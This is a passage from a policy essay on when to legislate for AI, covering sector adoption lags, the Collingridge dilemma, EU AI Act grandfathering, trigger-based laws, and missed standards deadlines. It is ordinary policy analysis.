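An average lag can be long even if one sector moves quickly. If nine sectors take fifteen years to integrate AI and a tenth takes one year, the average is 13.6 years. A legislature that relied on that average and waited five years to start work would begin four years after the fast sector had integrated AI.

Software is the obvious candidate for the tenth sector. Developers at one company doubled their output within a year and let AI take over much of the reviewing. Anyone applying the timing condition should therefore use the lag of the fastest organisations that could cause the harm. For bank credit decisions, those are the most aggressive lenders, and a survey of all firms is weak evidence about them.

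The economy-wide average is still the right figure for some harms. Mass unemployment requires large job cuts across many sectors, not just one fast industry. A government planning for it can therefore reasonably look at the average. But slow average diffusion doesn't help a programmer who loses her job in a fast sector. Legislators can write rules for the sectors that adopt AI first, which usually takes less time than agreeing on a law for the whole economy.

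### The Collingridge dilemma

The condition measures time until harm, but a technology may become too difficult to change before then. David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). In *Adaptive AI Laws*, Skladany adds a political reason: a successful technology creates billionaires who can influence later rules.

The AI Act entrenches some existing systems by law. A high-risk system that is lawfully on the market before the rules apply may stay there without meeting them, as long as its design doesn't significantly change. The 2026 amendment clarifies that this exemption covers every unit of the same type and model. A company that sells one copy of a program for screening job applications in November 2027 could therefore go on selling identical copies for years. It would lose the exemption if it substantially redesigned the program, so the rule discourages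 improvement. Postponing the rules also gives companies more time to qualify for the exemption.

One reply is to use an earlier deadline. If a hospital would find a system too costly to abandon after three years of use, and the harm appears after eight, then the deadline D should be three years. Slow integration still gives law some time under this stricter test, because organisations that have barely started using a system can't yet be locked into it.

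Skladany proposes another option, passing laws now that take effect only when specified conditions are met. If job losses passed a set level, for example, extra unemployment benefits would begin automatically. Legislators could also use sliding scales, with stricter duties for more capable models. Most of the lead time then falls before the trigger, when there is less pressure, and the lead time after it could be just days.

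Triggers work best when officials can measure them well before the worst of the harm, as they can with unemployment. They would do little against an attack that is the first sign of trouble. They can also become outdated, like the computing thresholds in the California and New York bills. Skladany replies that legislators can amend the triggers, though they need time to do so.

The European Commission had proposed a different trigger, under which the high-risk rules would start once the supporting standards were ready. Leaseurope (2026), the association of European leasing companies, explains that legislators chose fixed dates instead. Tying the start date to standards protects companies from rules they can't yet follow. But it would also have made loan applicants wait longer for protection whenever the standard-setters fell behind, regardless of what was happening to those applicants.

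### Time that nobody uses

Slow diffusion helps law adapt only if institutions use the extra time. In May 2023, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write the high-risk standards by April 2025. The European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, records that they missed both that deadline and a second one in August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

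Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, complains that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time" with the postponement. She considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and the changes largely cosmetic. A critic who wanted stricter rules could make the same complaint about the delay, because postponing a rule doesn't improve it or prepare anyone for it.

Kapoor and Narayanan describe a similar failure in the United States. People who disagree about almost everything else in AI policy support transparency requirements, audits and legal protection for safety researchers, but as of May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan had seen no concrete federal action on any of these. They mention a letter from members of Congress urging better coordination on cyber risks, but note that it had not yet led to action.

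The condition already allows for this, because procrastination makes S later and missed deadlines make L longer. The error is to estimate S and L from official plans instead of past performance. The EU's planned lead time for the high-risk rules has already grown by a quarter. It is reasonable to expect something similar for the next major AI statute, and the date of 2 December 2027 remains uncertain until the standards exist. Under the regulation, the Commission is to have the supporting measures ready in due time.

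The case against acting early is also weaker if legislators won't use the extra time. If they will do nothing until the ninth year of a ten-year grace period, the alternative to passing a flawed law now is rushing one through later.

### What waiting can buy

Lawmakers can write better rules once they have experience to draw on. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that after the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to distribute any description of bomb-making on the internet. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. The US government also tried to restrict encryption software. Those restrictions would have done considerable damage had they lasted, because encryption later became the basis of online banking and shopping.

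The AI Act benefited from its slow passage too. The Commission proposed it in 2021, before ChatGPT, and the Council and the European Parliament added a chapter on general-purpose models, which include large language models, before it passed. If the Act had passed in 2022, it would have largely failed to cover these models.

But some of what the EU learned came from rules already in force. The Act originally required all companies that provide or use AI systems to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. Businesses reported that this was a heavy burden, especially for small firms, and under the 2026 amendment they need only take measures that support such knowledge. Legislators would have had more trouble discovering this problem if they had waited to apply the rule. Applying the law in stages let them test one part while the others were still pending.

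The same amendment bans AI systems for making child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. It defines in detail what counts as realistic, what consent requires and which safeguards a general image generator must have. Much of that detail reflects years of seeing how people misuse such tools. Waiting therefore gave legislators a more precise rule, but it also delayed protection. An app that produced fake nude pictures of women became notorious in June 2019, and a single user could make one from a single photograph. The ban has applied only since 2 December 2026, more than seven years later, which was too late for the first women in those pictures.
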